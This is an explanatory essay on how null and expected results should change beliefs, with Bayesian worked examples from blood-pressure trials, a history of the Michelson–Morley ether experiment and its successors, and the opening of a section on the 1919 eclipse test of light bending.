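# Null Results, Expected Results and Hindsight in Scientific Reasoning

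## What a null result is and how evidence should change a belief

A null result is one that does not show the effect a study was designed to detect. A drug trial in which the treated patients do no better than the others gives a null result, and so does a detector that runs for a year and records nothing above its background noise. Null results occur in every empirical science, and scientists have argued for more than a century over what follows from them, with some concluding that the effect does not exist and others that nothing has been discovered. It is also unclear how much anyone learns from a study that finds exactly what everybody expected. According to probability theory, how far either kind of result should change a belief depends on how probable the result was if the belief is true, compared with how probable it was if the belief is false.

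### Precise nulls, imprecise nulls and failed experiments

Suppose a team tests a new drug for high blood pressure against a placebo. Before seeing any data, the team decides that a reduction of less than 5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) would not justify the drug's cost and side effects. That figure is the smallest effect of interest, the size below which an effect would not matter for the question asked.

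The team enrols 900 patients and finds that blood pressure fell by 0.5 mmHg more in the drug group than in the placebo group. A rival team with 36 patients finds a difference of 2.5 mmHg. Each team computes a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as far from zero as the one it observed if the drug does nothing and the assumptions of the statistical model hold. Both get 0.62, which is conventionally called "non-significant" because it is above 0.05. The p-values alone therefore don't distinguish the two trials.

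The confidence intervals are very different, though. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at the 5% level. It runs from −1.5 to 2.5 mmHg in the large trial and from about −7 to 12 mmHg in the small one. The large trial's result is a precise null, because every effect in its interval is too small to matter. The small trial's result is an imprecise null, compatible with a useless drug, an excellent one or a harmful one. Martin Burton of Cochrane UK, part of a network that reviews medical evidence, writes that when a large body of evidence gives a precise null, doctors can conclude that for practical purposes the treatment does not work and that further trials are unnecessary.

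A failed experiment can look just like a precise null. If a packing error gave the placebo to both groups in another trial of 900 patients, the estimate would come out close to zero with a narrow interval, but the trial would contain no information about the drug. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, gives a cruder example, a fossil-hunting expedition whose truck breaks down on the way to the site. The drug trial lacks what regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between treatments when there is one. The US FDA's guidance on choosing control groups has a section on this, with headings for equivalence trials on historical evidence of sensitivity to drug effects and proper conduct of the trial. In a laboratory, an experimenter can often check sensitivity more directly by feeding in a signal of known size and seeing whether the apparatus registers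 it.

People easily misinterpret p-values and confidence intervals. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) write in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that no interpretation of these concepts is at once "simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof". A p-value of 0.62 does not mean that the drug has a 62% chance of being useless. The calculation assumes that the drug is useless, so it cannot measure how probable that is. The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval is the share of intervals, computed in the same way from study after study, that would contain the true effect, not the chance that one particular interval does. Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical tests* (2016) also warns against expecting 95% of future estimates to fall inside the current interval, since usually far fewer will.

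The last tool is power, the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. For an effect of 5 mmHg, the trial with 900 patients has a power of nearly 100% and the trial with 36 has about 17%. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replication of null results* that a study with 80% power will still give a null result 20% of the time when the assumed effect is real. They add that readers need to know which effect size the researchers assumed when they calculated the power, and that a study meant to show the absence of an effect should use methods designed for that, such as equivalence tests or Bayes factors.

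### From prior to posterior

The probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a result into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, illustrates the step with a card. A player who glimpses only that a card is red should raise the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/26. Bayes' theorem generalises this. For a hypothesis H and an observation O,

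P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O).

Writing the same equation for "not H" (¬H) and dividing one by the other removes P(O), which is often the hardest quantity to estimate:

P(H | O) / P(¬H | O) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(O | H) / P(O | ¬H)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

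Suppose a blood-pressure trial has about 280 patients, enough for 80% power to detect an effect of 5 mmHg. Its false-positive rate, the chance of a significant result when the drug does nothing, is 5%. For simplicity, assume the drug either lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg or does nothing. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a null result has one of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the drug works should end up about 94% confident after a significant result and about 17% confident after a null.

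If the team can afford only about 75 patients, power falls to 30%. The likelihood ratio of a null becomes 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and belief drops only from 50% to about 42%. The drug and the reported result, "non-significant", would be the same, but this null would be much weaker evidence.

Finally, someone who is already 90% sure that the drug works expects the larger trial to find a significant result. That result would raise their belief to about 99%. A null result would lower it to about 65%, so they should still think that the drug probably works, even though the trial was well run.

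| Prior | Power | Result | Chance of this result | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | significant | 42.5% | 16 | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | null | 57.5% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | significant | 17.5% | 6 | 86% |
| 50% | 30% | null | 82.5% | 0.74 | 42% |
| 90% | 80% | significant | 72.5% | 16 | 99% |
| 90% | 80% | null | 27.5% | 0.21 | 65% |

At the conventional 5% significance threshold and 80% power, a significant result counts 16 to 1 in favor of an effect, while a null result counts only about 5 to 1 against it. At that threshold, the two are equally strong evidence only when power is 95%, at 19 to 1 each. Researchers who plan for 80% power have therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, a study in which a null result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

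A hypothesis can remain improbable despite a high likelihood ratio. Stephens stresses that an observation can confirm a hypothesis and still leave it very improbable. If only one in a hundred drugs of this type works, a significant result from a trial with 80% power raises the probability that the drug works from 1% to about 14%.

### Why expected results move beliefs less

The fourth column of the table gives the probability of each result, as judged before the trial. For the person at 90%, a significant result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%, which leaves 27.5% for a null. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.725 × 99.3% + 0.275 × 65.5% = 90%, which equals the prior. The same calculation gives 50% for both trials that start at 50%.

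This always happens. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule the name in his title; statisticians know it as a case of the law of total expectation. The derivation takes two lines. Either the evidence E turns up or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E).

Since P(E) and P(¬E) add up to 1, this rearranges to

[P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H | ¬E)] × P(¬E).

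When there are two possible results, multiplying the size of each shift in belief by its probability must give the same number, so the more likely result must bring the smaller shift. At a prior of 90%, the significant result has a probability of 0.725 and raises belief by about 9.3 percentage points, while the null has a probability of 0.275 and lowers it by about 24.5 points, and both products are about 6.7.

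This always holds when there are only two possible results. When there are more, it usually holds, but a result can be improbable under every hypothesis. For example, a difference of exactly 3.172 mmHg is very unlikely, but if it is about equally unlikely under both hypotheses, it should hardly change anyone's belief. An expected result can still be useful. The significant result multiplies the odds by 16 whatever the prior was, so for the person who began at 90%, it cuts the probability of being wrong from 10% to 0.7%. That can matter a great deal when deciding whether to give a drug to millions of people.

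Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how courts reasoned about them. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to look virtuous. They counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Judges who reason this way expect to become surer of her guilt whatever they observe, which is inconsistent with the laws of probability. If a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence of innocence. Anyone who looked at a single trial would have heard only half of the argument, which is why Yudkowsky thinks scientists should write down their predictions in advance.

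Research can be useful even though nobody can expect a study to shift their belief in a chosen direction. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents a Bayesian theorem that an informed decision is never worse in expectation than an uninformed one. Suppose a health service gains one unit by adopting a drug that works and loses one by adopting a drug that does not. At a prior of 50%, adopting the drug without a trial is worth nothing on average. Running the 80%-power trial and adopting the drug only after a significant result is worth 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.375 units. At a prior of 90%, the trial is worth nothing for this decision, because the probability that the drug works would still be 65% after a null result and the service would adopt it anyway.

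### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

The best-known maxim about null results is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to a quarrel among geologists in the 1890s over "erratics", boulders unlike the rock around them. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had brought some of England's erratics over as anchors, and asked where the supposed glacier had left its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at the front of moving ice. In 1895 Thomas Sheppard replied that geologists might already have found one, and that in any case, as his colleague Dugald Bell had remarked, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Two years later Bell used a lack of evidence to argue against a different theory. He wrote that if the sea had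 once covered the land, it should have left traces in countless places, and that the few traces people cited probably had another cause.

A century later, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) applied the maxim to medicine in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected that doctors called a trial "negative" whenever it found no significant difference, as if it had shown that there was none, though most such trials were too small to show this. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978–79 with p-values above 0.1, of which only 30% had a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

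Their worst example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection that seals off bleeding veins. A calculation had shown that 1,800 patients were needed, but the researchers enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of getting a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Under the odds rule, 5% power and a 5% false-positive rate give a null result a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the result should not have changed anyone's belief about whether that worthwhile difference existed.

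Counting nulls can also hide a real effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five reached significance, and doctors were slow to see the treatment's value, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Suppose, for illustration, that each trial had 20% power. Each of the nineteen nulls then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.80/0.95, and each of the five significant results multiplies them by 0.20/0.05. Together, the 24 results multiply the odds by about 39.

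On the Bayesian view, the maxim is false if taken literally. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Yudkowsky uses an example from the wartime internment of Japanese-Americans. At a hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, later governor of California, that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that a fifth column, an organised body of saboteurs, was biding its time. Yudkowsky answers that a fifth column might hold back, but an absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no fifth column, so it should have lowered Warren's belief in one.

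A reader of the post objected that officials had at least three possibilities in mind: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation. The objection is a good one, but some invented numbers show its limits. Suppose the three priors are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the chances of a quiet period are 100%, 20% and 80%. After the quiet, the probability of a disciplined organisation rises from 30% to 34%, while that of scattered saboteurs falls from 30% to 9%. The probability that there are saboteurs of any sort therefore falls from 60% to 43%. On numbers like these, Warren could have concluded from the quiet that any saboteurs were probably disciplined, but not that the danger was greater than he had thought.

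Strevens calls the general point the "risk principle". If one outcome of an experiment would support a hypothesis, some other outcome must count against it. For the principle to apply, Stephens says, someone must have looked, the evidence must be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must use everything they know. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless nobody went outside to look or a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. Both exceptions are failed experiments in the sense used above, with a likelihood ratio of 1.

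The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) accepts the Bayesian argument but explains that the maxim survives because absence is often such weak evidence that calling it no evidence does no harm. His main example is a search for a fossil intermediate between two species. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a form existed and, if it did, a 1% chance that the expedition will find a specimen. Finding one would settle the matter, but finding nothing lowers the probability that the form existed only from 50% to 49.7%.

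So Altman and Bland are right about imprecise nulls, and the Bayesians are right about precise ones. The two blood-pressure trials with the same p-value of 0.62 make this exact, if one uses the estimates themselves instead of the bare verdict "non-significant". When chance errors follow the usual bell curve, the likelihood ratio for an effect of size d against no effect is

exp[d(2x − d) / 2s²],

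where x is the estimate and s its standard error, the typical size of the chance error (1 mmHg in the trial of 900, 5 mmHg in the trial of 36). For an effect of 5 mmHg, the small trial's estimate of 2.5 gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The large trial's estimate of 0.5 gives about 1 to 22,000 against. Had the small trial found 4 mmHg, its p-value would have been 0.42, still nowhere near significance, and its likelihood ratio would have been 1.35 in favour of the drug. A null result can be evidence for the effect it failed to establish.

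The formula also shows the limit of a precise null result. The trial of 900 patients gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between an effect of 1 mmHg and no effect. The trial is strong evidence against an effect large enough to make the drug worth taking, but it can't distinguish a tiny effect from none, so researchers have to specify the smallest effect of interest first.

Strevens defends the maxim in another way, by reading it as a claim about objective evidence, meaning evidence whose weight scientists can agree on. Everyone agrees that an expedition that fails to find the intermediate form counts against its existence, but experts disagree about how much, because they disagree about how often such animals fossilised and where. He argues that agreeing on the direction of the evidence is not much use without agreeing on its strength, because nobody can say whether the form never existed or the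 search was too short. This seems right for fossils, but it has less force in a clinical trial with a stated effect size, where researchers can calculate the probability of a null result from the sample size and the spread of the measurements, as long as the trial worked as intended.

Brewer thinks that probability leaves something out even in a case about rocks. Many geologists think certain rocks form only where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. These rocks are almost absent from the record before about a billion years ago, and some geologists infer that modern plate tectonics had not yet started. Others reply that older rocks of this kind may not have survived. Brewer argues that researchers should treat the absence as evidence anyway, because doing so pushes them to investigate whether the rocks would have survived. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is hard to see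 how it supports the belief that plate tectonics had not started. Robert Stern, the geologist at the centre of the case, argues that the rocks would have survived, which amounts to arguing that the search had high power.

Altman and Bland end with possible harms, where waiting for significance carries its own risks. They advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether anyone has collected any data, and then to ask for an estimate of the association rather than just a p-value. They think the need for a better study depends on how serious the suspected harm is and how many people are exposed to it.

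## The Michelson–Morley experiment and the missing ether wind

In July 1887, in Cleveland, Ohio, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time believed carried light waves. Researchers who test a drug have to choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, but the Earth's speed around the Sun fixed the size of the effect Michelson and Morley were looking for. They found almost nothing, and theirs became the most famous null result in physics.

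### An effect of known size

Physicists believed in the ether because light behaves as a wave, and every other wave they knew of travelled through something. Sound has a fixed speed relative to the air, so they supposed light has a fixed speed relative to the ether. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second (km/s), a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If the ether stands still, an ether wind should blow through every laboratory at about that speed or faster.

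In 1818 Augustin Fresnel proposed that the ether is at rest except inside transparent substances such as water, which partly carry it along. Michelson and Morley thought that experiments had already proved the part about transparent substances. In 1886 they had measured the drag in moving water and got a coefficient of 0.434, against Fresnel's 0.438 (Cassini and Levinas, 2024, *How the Michelson and Morley Experiment Was Reinterpreted by Special Relativity*). Their 1887 experiment tested whether the ether outside such substances is at rest.

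An ether wind would be hard to detect because light has to come back to the observer. The wind would slow the light one way and speed it up the other, and the two effects would nearly cancel. The remaining effect would depend on the square of the ratio of the Earth's speed to light's, or one part in 100 million. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe light as an electromagnetic wave, thought no feasible instrument could detect it.

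Michelson's interferometer gets around this by comparing two beams. A half-reflecting glass splits a beam in two and sends the halves along arms at right angles. Mirrors send them back to overlap, which produces a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. If one path grows by a wavelength relative to the other, the pattern moves by one fringe.

Let L be the length of each arm, c the speed of light through the ether and v the speed of the wind. Along the wind, the round trip takes

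L/(c − v) + L/(c + v) = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/c²).

Across the wind, the light has to travel at a slant, because the mirror moves on while the light is in flight. If the one-way trip takes a time t, Pythagoras' theorem gives (ct)² = L² + (vt)², so the round trip takes

(2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) ≈ (2L/c)(1 + v²/2c²).

The times differ by (L/c)(v²/c²), which corresponds to a distance of L(v²/c²). Turning the apparatus through 90° swaps the arms, so the pattern should move by twice that distance, 2L(v²/c²). The light path in each arm was about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. With v²/c² equal to 1/100,000,000, the expected shift was 2 × 20,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.4 of a fringe.

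Michelson had tried the experiment in 1881 with a much shorter light path. He overlooked the slant in the path of the light travelling across the ether wind, and so expected twice the correct shift. The correct shift was only 0.04 of a fringe, and the observational error was about 0.02. He saw no shift and declared the hypothesis of a stationary ether erroneous. If one treats 0.02 as a standard error, a reading of zero gives a likelihood ratio of only about 7 to 1 against the wind. In their 1887 paper, *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, Michelson and Morley concede that the earlier conclusion "might well be questioned".

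For the new attempt they mounted the mirrors on a stone slab 1.5 metres square, which floated on mercury so that it could turn without distortion. Repeated reflections made the path about ten times longer. The slab turned once every six minutes while the observer read the position of a fringe at sixteen marks around the circle. The observer did this for six turns at a time, near noon and near six in the evening.

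Michelson and Morley concluded that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected one (0.02 of a fringe) and probably less than a fortieth (0.01 of a fringe). Their limit on the speed of the wind was much looser. Because the shift grows with the square of the speed, a shift 40 times smaller than expected implies a speed only √40, or about 6, times smaller. The wind was therefore certainly slower than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed (7.5 km/s) and probably slower than a sixth (5 km/s).

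The readings were messier than these figures suggest. In the noon readings for July 8, the fringes drifted by about 0.6 of a fringe over an average turn, more than the whole predicted effect. In principle, the drift can be distinguished from the effect of an ether wind, which has to repeat every half turn. In *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*, the physicist Thomas Roberts shows that the drift was not as steady as the analysis assumed. He finds that the small wobble left in the data is not statistically significant, and that the published upper limits stand.

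The predicted shift of 0.4 fringe was large enough to detect despite such errors. Even if the standard error was really a tenth of a fringe, ten times the smallest difference the observer could read on the scale, a result of 0.01 would be about 2,000 times less probable under the predicted shift than under no shift. If physicists had predicted only "some wind", of unknown speed, the same readings would have ruled out strong winds but not weak ones.

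Two explanations could account for the result without changing the theory of light. The solar system's own motion through the ether might have happened to cancel the Earth's orbital motion that July. Michelson and Morley thought this quite unlikely and promised to repeat the measurement every three months, but they never did. The laboratory walls, or the wooden cover over the mirrors, might also have kept the wind out. They could check that the fringes responded when they moved a mirror, but nobody could test the apparatus with an ether wind of known speed. Others later repeated the experiment at different altitudes and under transparent covers, and still found no wind near the predicted strength.

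### Which assumption was false?

The predicted shift of 0.4 of a fringe depended on more than a stationary ether. In a list they describe as incomplete, Cassini and Levinas give seven assumptions: the Earth moves at about 30 km/s; the ether is roughly at rest relative to the Sun; the Earth does not drag it; light has a constant speed relative to the ether; velocities add in the ordinary way, so light meets a moving Earth at c + v or c − v; light is a wave that produces fringes; and the arms keep their length when the apparatus turns. If these together imply a shift and there is none, it follows only that at least one of them is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point that a physics experiment tests a group of hypotheses, never one alone.

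Which assumption a null result should make people doubt most depends on how confident they were in each beforehand. To use invented numbers, a physicist in 1887 might have been 99.9% sure that the Earth moves and 80% sure that it does not drag the ether. If a null is certain when either assumption is false and impossible when both are true, the result raises the probability that the Earth stands still from 0.1% to just 0.5%, and the probability of drag from 20% to over 99%. An astronomer in the early 1600s who was also 80% sure that there is no drag, but only 50% sure that the Earth moves, should have become 83% sure from the same result that it doesn't move. Cassini and Levinas think an experiment like this might have considerably delayed the acceptance of Copernicus.

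The obvious explanation was that the Earth carries the nearby ether along completely, as George Stokes had proposed in 1845. But the Earth's motion makes the apparent positions of stars shift slightly over the year, which is called aberration, and Stokes could explain this only by assuming a flow of ether that Hendrik Lorentz showed to be impossible. Michelson and Morley therefore wrote a purely negative conclusion, saying that their result refuted Fresnel's explanation of aberration and noting Lorentz's objection to Stokes. They suggested repeating the experiment on a mountain top, where the ether might move past more freely.

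George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 proposed instead that the arms of the apparatus change length. If an object moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), the light takes equally long in both arms and the shift disappears. The required change is tiny, about 6 centimetres in the diameter of the Earth. In August 1892 Lorentz was still asking Lord Rayleigh whether everyone had overlooked something in the theory of the experiment, according to a letter that Harvey Brown quotes in *The origins of length contraction*. Brown also corrects the usual story by pointing out that the null result fixes only the ratio between the lengths of the two arms, and that Lorentz allowed a family of deformations, including one in which objects swell sideways.

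In his special theory of relativity, published in 1905, Einstein gave up the ordinary addition of velocities. The theory has two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. Together they imply that every such observer measures the same speed of light, so the round trip takes 2L/c in either arm and the expected result is null. Einstein called the ether "superfluous", which is a weaker claim than saying it does not exist.

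### When is a rescue ad hoc?

Philosophers often cite the contraction as an example of an ad hoc hypothesis, one added to a theory only to save it from a conflicting result. Wanting to save a theory is not wrong in itself, but Karl Popper objected to rescues that cannot be tested independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Elie Zahar's finer division, in which a hypothesis may be ad hoc because it has no new consequences, because none of its new consequences have been confirmed, or because it clashes with the spirit of the research programme it rescues.

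Under the rule for updating beliefs, a contraction of exactly the right size fits the data as well as any theory could, because it makes the null result certain. But its prior probability is low, because among all the ways in which length might depend on speed, it is the one that would hide the ether wind. An independent reason to expect contraction would raise that prior, and Lorentz offered one, based on a hypothesis about how the forces between molecules change in moving bodies. FitzGerald's short note had no such support, so the charge that the contraction was ad hoc is fairer against him.

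Popper himself wrote in 1934 that the contraction had no testable consequences. He later withdrew this, but a test was already in print. Kennedy and Thorndike (1932), in *Experimental Establishment of the Relativity of Time*, had used an interferometer with arms of unequal length. Under contraction alone, motion through the ether lengthens the light's travel time by the same factor in both arms, which an instrument with equal arms cannot show. If the two light paths differ by a length Δs, the times differ by

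Δs / (c√(1 − v²/c²)),

and this should rise and fall as the Earth's rotation and orbit change its speed v through the ether. Thorndike (1930) had worked out in his thesis that a fixed ether with contraction and one universal time predicts a positive result. In relativity, the atoms that emit the light also run slow by √(1 − v²/c²), and the change cancels.

Kennedy and Thorndike used a path difference of 318 millimetres, mounted the optics on fused quartz in a vacuum, and held the temperature steady to about a thousandth of a degree. They photographed the interference rings every half hour, and whoever measured a plate did not know what time of day it had been exposed. The daily changes corresponded to a speed of 24 ± 19 km/s and the slower changes over several months to 15 ± 4 km/s. Taken at face value, the second figure is not a null result, but they set it aside because its error reflected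 only the consistency of the readings and its direction was 123° away from that of the daily effect. Combining the two gave 10 ± 10 km/s. They admitted that more data would have helped.

Kennedy and Thorndike's null result is less decisive than that of 1887, because the size of the predicted effect depended on the unknown speed of the solar system. They argued that this speed should be large, since nebulae move relative to one another at thousands of kilometres per second. Their test also assumed that moving objects contract only lengthwise. If objects instead shrink lengthwise by a factor of 1 − v²/c² and sideways by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), both experiments give nulls even if time is universal. The experiment therefore showed that the simplest form of contraction was testable and probably false, but a defender of the ether could still adjust the deformation or let clocks slow down as well.

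### Dayton Miller's positive readings

Other physicists repeated the experiment for decades. HyperPhysics' *Michelson-Morley Experiment* tabulates some of the results. The last column below applies the square-root rule to them, with 30 km/s as the expected speed.

| Experiment | Expected shift (fringes) | Observed shift (fringes) | Equivalent speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, 1881 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 21 |
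| Michelson and Morley, 1887 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 4.7 |
| Morley and Miller, 1902–04 | 1.13 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Illingworth, 1927 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 2.3 |
| Joos, 1930 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 1.5 |

Dayton Miller, Morley's partner in the third of these, later disagreed. In the 1920s he took an interferometer up Mount Wilson in California, reasoning that an ether dragged along at sea level might move more freely at altitude, and he reported a wind of about 8 km/s. According to the Einstein Papers Project, the astronomer Arthur Eddington objected that if altitude mattered, mountain observatories should see a different aberration of starlight, and they did not. Einstein suspected that temperature differences explained Miller's result. Miller (1926) agreed in a letter to him that a difference of a tenth of a degree in the air along the light path would produce a displacement of the size observed, but he still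 defended the wind in 1933. Meanwhile, Kennedy ran a smaller interferometer in a sealed case filled with helium, where temperature was easier to control, and found no effect.

When Miller died, his data had no accepted explanation. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed them and attributed the signal partly to chance fluctuations in the readings and partly to temperature. This convinced most physicists, although the link to temperature was loose. *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013), whose conclusions favour a real ether drift, quotes Shankland's team as admitting that they could not establish a "direct and general quantitative correlation" between the signal and conditions in the hut.

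Roberts gives a better explanation: Miller's averaging made drift look like a signal. In one typical run the pattern drifted by about 6 fringes, while the "signal" Miller extracted had an amplitude of 0.06 fringes. Miller averaged twenty turns, subtracted a straight line for the drift and then averaged the two halves of the turn. This removes every slow variation except those that fit into half a turn, so irregular drift looks like a smooth wave with the period Miller expected. Roberts modelled the drift directly in 67 runs. He excluded 14 as too unstable, including all nine that showed any remaining signal. The other 53 showed none, which limits the wind to 6 km/s at 90% confidence. The exclusions are less worrying because Illingworth and Joos had already set lower limits.

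Roberts thinks people accepted or rejected Miller's result mostly according to their prejudices. That seems too harsh. Physicists could not say what had gone wrong in Miller's experiment, but they had several null results from instruments with better temperature control, and a single conflicting result from a drifting instrument was more likely to be an error than a discovery. They did scrutinize Miller's positive result far more than the null results, even though Michelson and Morley's analysis had the same flaw as Miller's.

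The best modern tests have to deal with the same kind of false signal. Nagel, Parker and colleagues (2014), in *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10⁻¹⁸*, compared microwaves in two sapphire crystals set at right angles, cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero and rotated every 100 seconds for a year. At twice the rotation rate, where an ether wind would appear, they found a variation about sixteen times larger than its stated error, which they attributed mainly to the Earth's magnetic field. A magnetic effect stays fixed relative to the laboratory, but an effect of direction in space should change as the Earth turns, so they looked for that change. They measured a fractional frequency shift of (9.2 ± 10.7) × 10⁻¹⁹, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

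That limit is tens of millions of times tighter than the one from 1887, though by the square-root rule the corresponding limit on speed is only several thousand times tighter. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (2025) still gives 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁸ as the range of the most stringent direct limits on how much the speed of light varies with direction. *The light speed vs the observer* (2018) reports a limit of 7.1 × 10⁻¹² for the Kennedy–Thorndike question of whether the speed of light depends on the speed of the apparatus.

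### Did the null lead Einstein to relativity?

Einstein did not name the Michelson–Morley experiment in his 1905 paper on relativity. He mentioned "unsuccessful attempts" to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, but *Reconsidering Experiments* (2017) points out that he may have had other work in mind. Many textbooks nevertheless present relativity as the answer to Michelson and Morley's result. Robert Millikan, a younger colleague of Michelson's, described the theory as starting from a "generalization from Michelson's experiment", and in 1987 a centennial article in Physics Today still called the experiment "a driving force" behind it.

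In 1969 the historian Gerald Holton concluded from the sources then available that the experiment had played at most a small and indirect part in the origins of relativity. Einstein wrote in 1954 that it had played "no role or at least no decisive role" in his struggle with the problem, and that he could not remember whether he had known of it in 1905. When he volunteered an account of the theory's origins, he usually pointed to aberration and to Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of light in moving water. *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) explains Holton's argument that the link with Michelson developed later, partly because relativity had few experimental confirmations in its early years and teachers needed one.

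Later evidence complicates this. Letters show that in September 1899 Einstein read a review by Wilhelm Wien that covered thirteen ether experiments, with two paragraphs on Michelson and Morley's. John Stachel, who edited the letters, agreed with Holton about Michelson but argued that ether-wind experiments as a group had mattered to Einstein. Einstein's 1922 lecture in Kyoto does not settle the question, because it survives only in Japanese notes and the translations conflict. In one, Einstein says that as a student he "came to know the strange result", while in another he says what he would have realised "if I had known" it.

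Van Dongen (2009), in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, also discusses a talk Einstein gave at a Chicago school in May 1921. According to a listener's notes, Einstein said that as a student he had wondered how to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and then found that such experiments already existed, "in particular by your compatriot, Michelson". He may have been flattering his hosts. Van Dongen trusts this early account more than later ones because it fits the letters of 1899. He also argues that Einstein later came to believe that theorists find new laws mainly through mathematics, and that this belief affected how he remembered his own work.

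Van Dongen makes a good case that Einstein knew of the result before 1905, but Einstein could have reached both postulates of special relativity without it. Cassini and Levinas observe that whenever Einstein later cited the experiment, he used it to support the principle that uniform motion is undetectable, never the constancy of the speed of light, which is what textbooks usually say it proved. The null result's influence on FitzGerald and Lorentz is much easier to document, and Einstein learned a good deal from Lorentz. The result changed physicists' reasoning within two years, though at first it led them to try to repair the ether theory. They interpreted it as evidence about the speed of light only once they had a theory in which that interpretation made sense.

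Some philosophers think a theory gains more support from facts it was not built to fit. If they are right, the dispute also affects how strongly the null result supports relativity. Others, such as Jarrett Leplin, reply that a theorist's private knowledge and intentions cannot alter a theory's standing. The answer makes little difference for relativity now, because Einstein could not have built it in 1905 to fit later results, such as those of Kennedy and Thorndike or of the sapphire crystal experiments in Berlin.

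## The 1919 eclipse and a deflection that theory had foretold

On 29 May 1919, during a total eclipse, two British expeditions photographed the stars around the Sun to find out whether its gravity bends starlight. Einstein's new theory of gravity predicted the size of the effect, so the astronomers, like Michelson and Morley, knew how large an effect to look for. Michelson and Morley had not found theirs, but the astronomers did, and the announcement that November made Einstein famous around the world. In 1980, two philosophers accused the astronomers of reaching their conclusion by throwing out the photographs that conflicted with it.

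### Three predictions and three telescopes

In 1911 Einstein assumed that light falls in a gravitational field just as matter does, and calculated that a ray of starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). British astronomers called this the Newtonian value, and it later emerged that Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar figure in 1804 using only Newton's physics. In 1915 Einstein completed general relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time, and found that the curvature near the Sun doubles the bending to 1.75 arcseconds. The theory has no adjustable quantity that could change this value. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, set out to determine whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight by 0.87 arcseconds, by 1.75 arcseconds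 or not at all.

The bending of a star's light makes the star appear slightly farther from the Sun. The shift is largest at the Sun's edge and shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the Sun's centre, so astronomers needed bright stars close to the Sun and an eclipse to make them visible. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, pointed out in 1917 that the 1919 eclipse would take place in front of the Hyades, an unusually bright star cluster.

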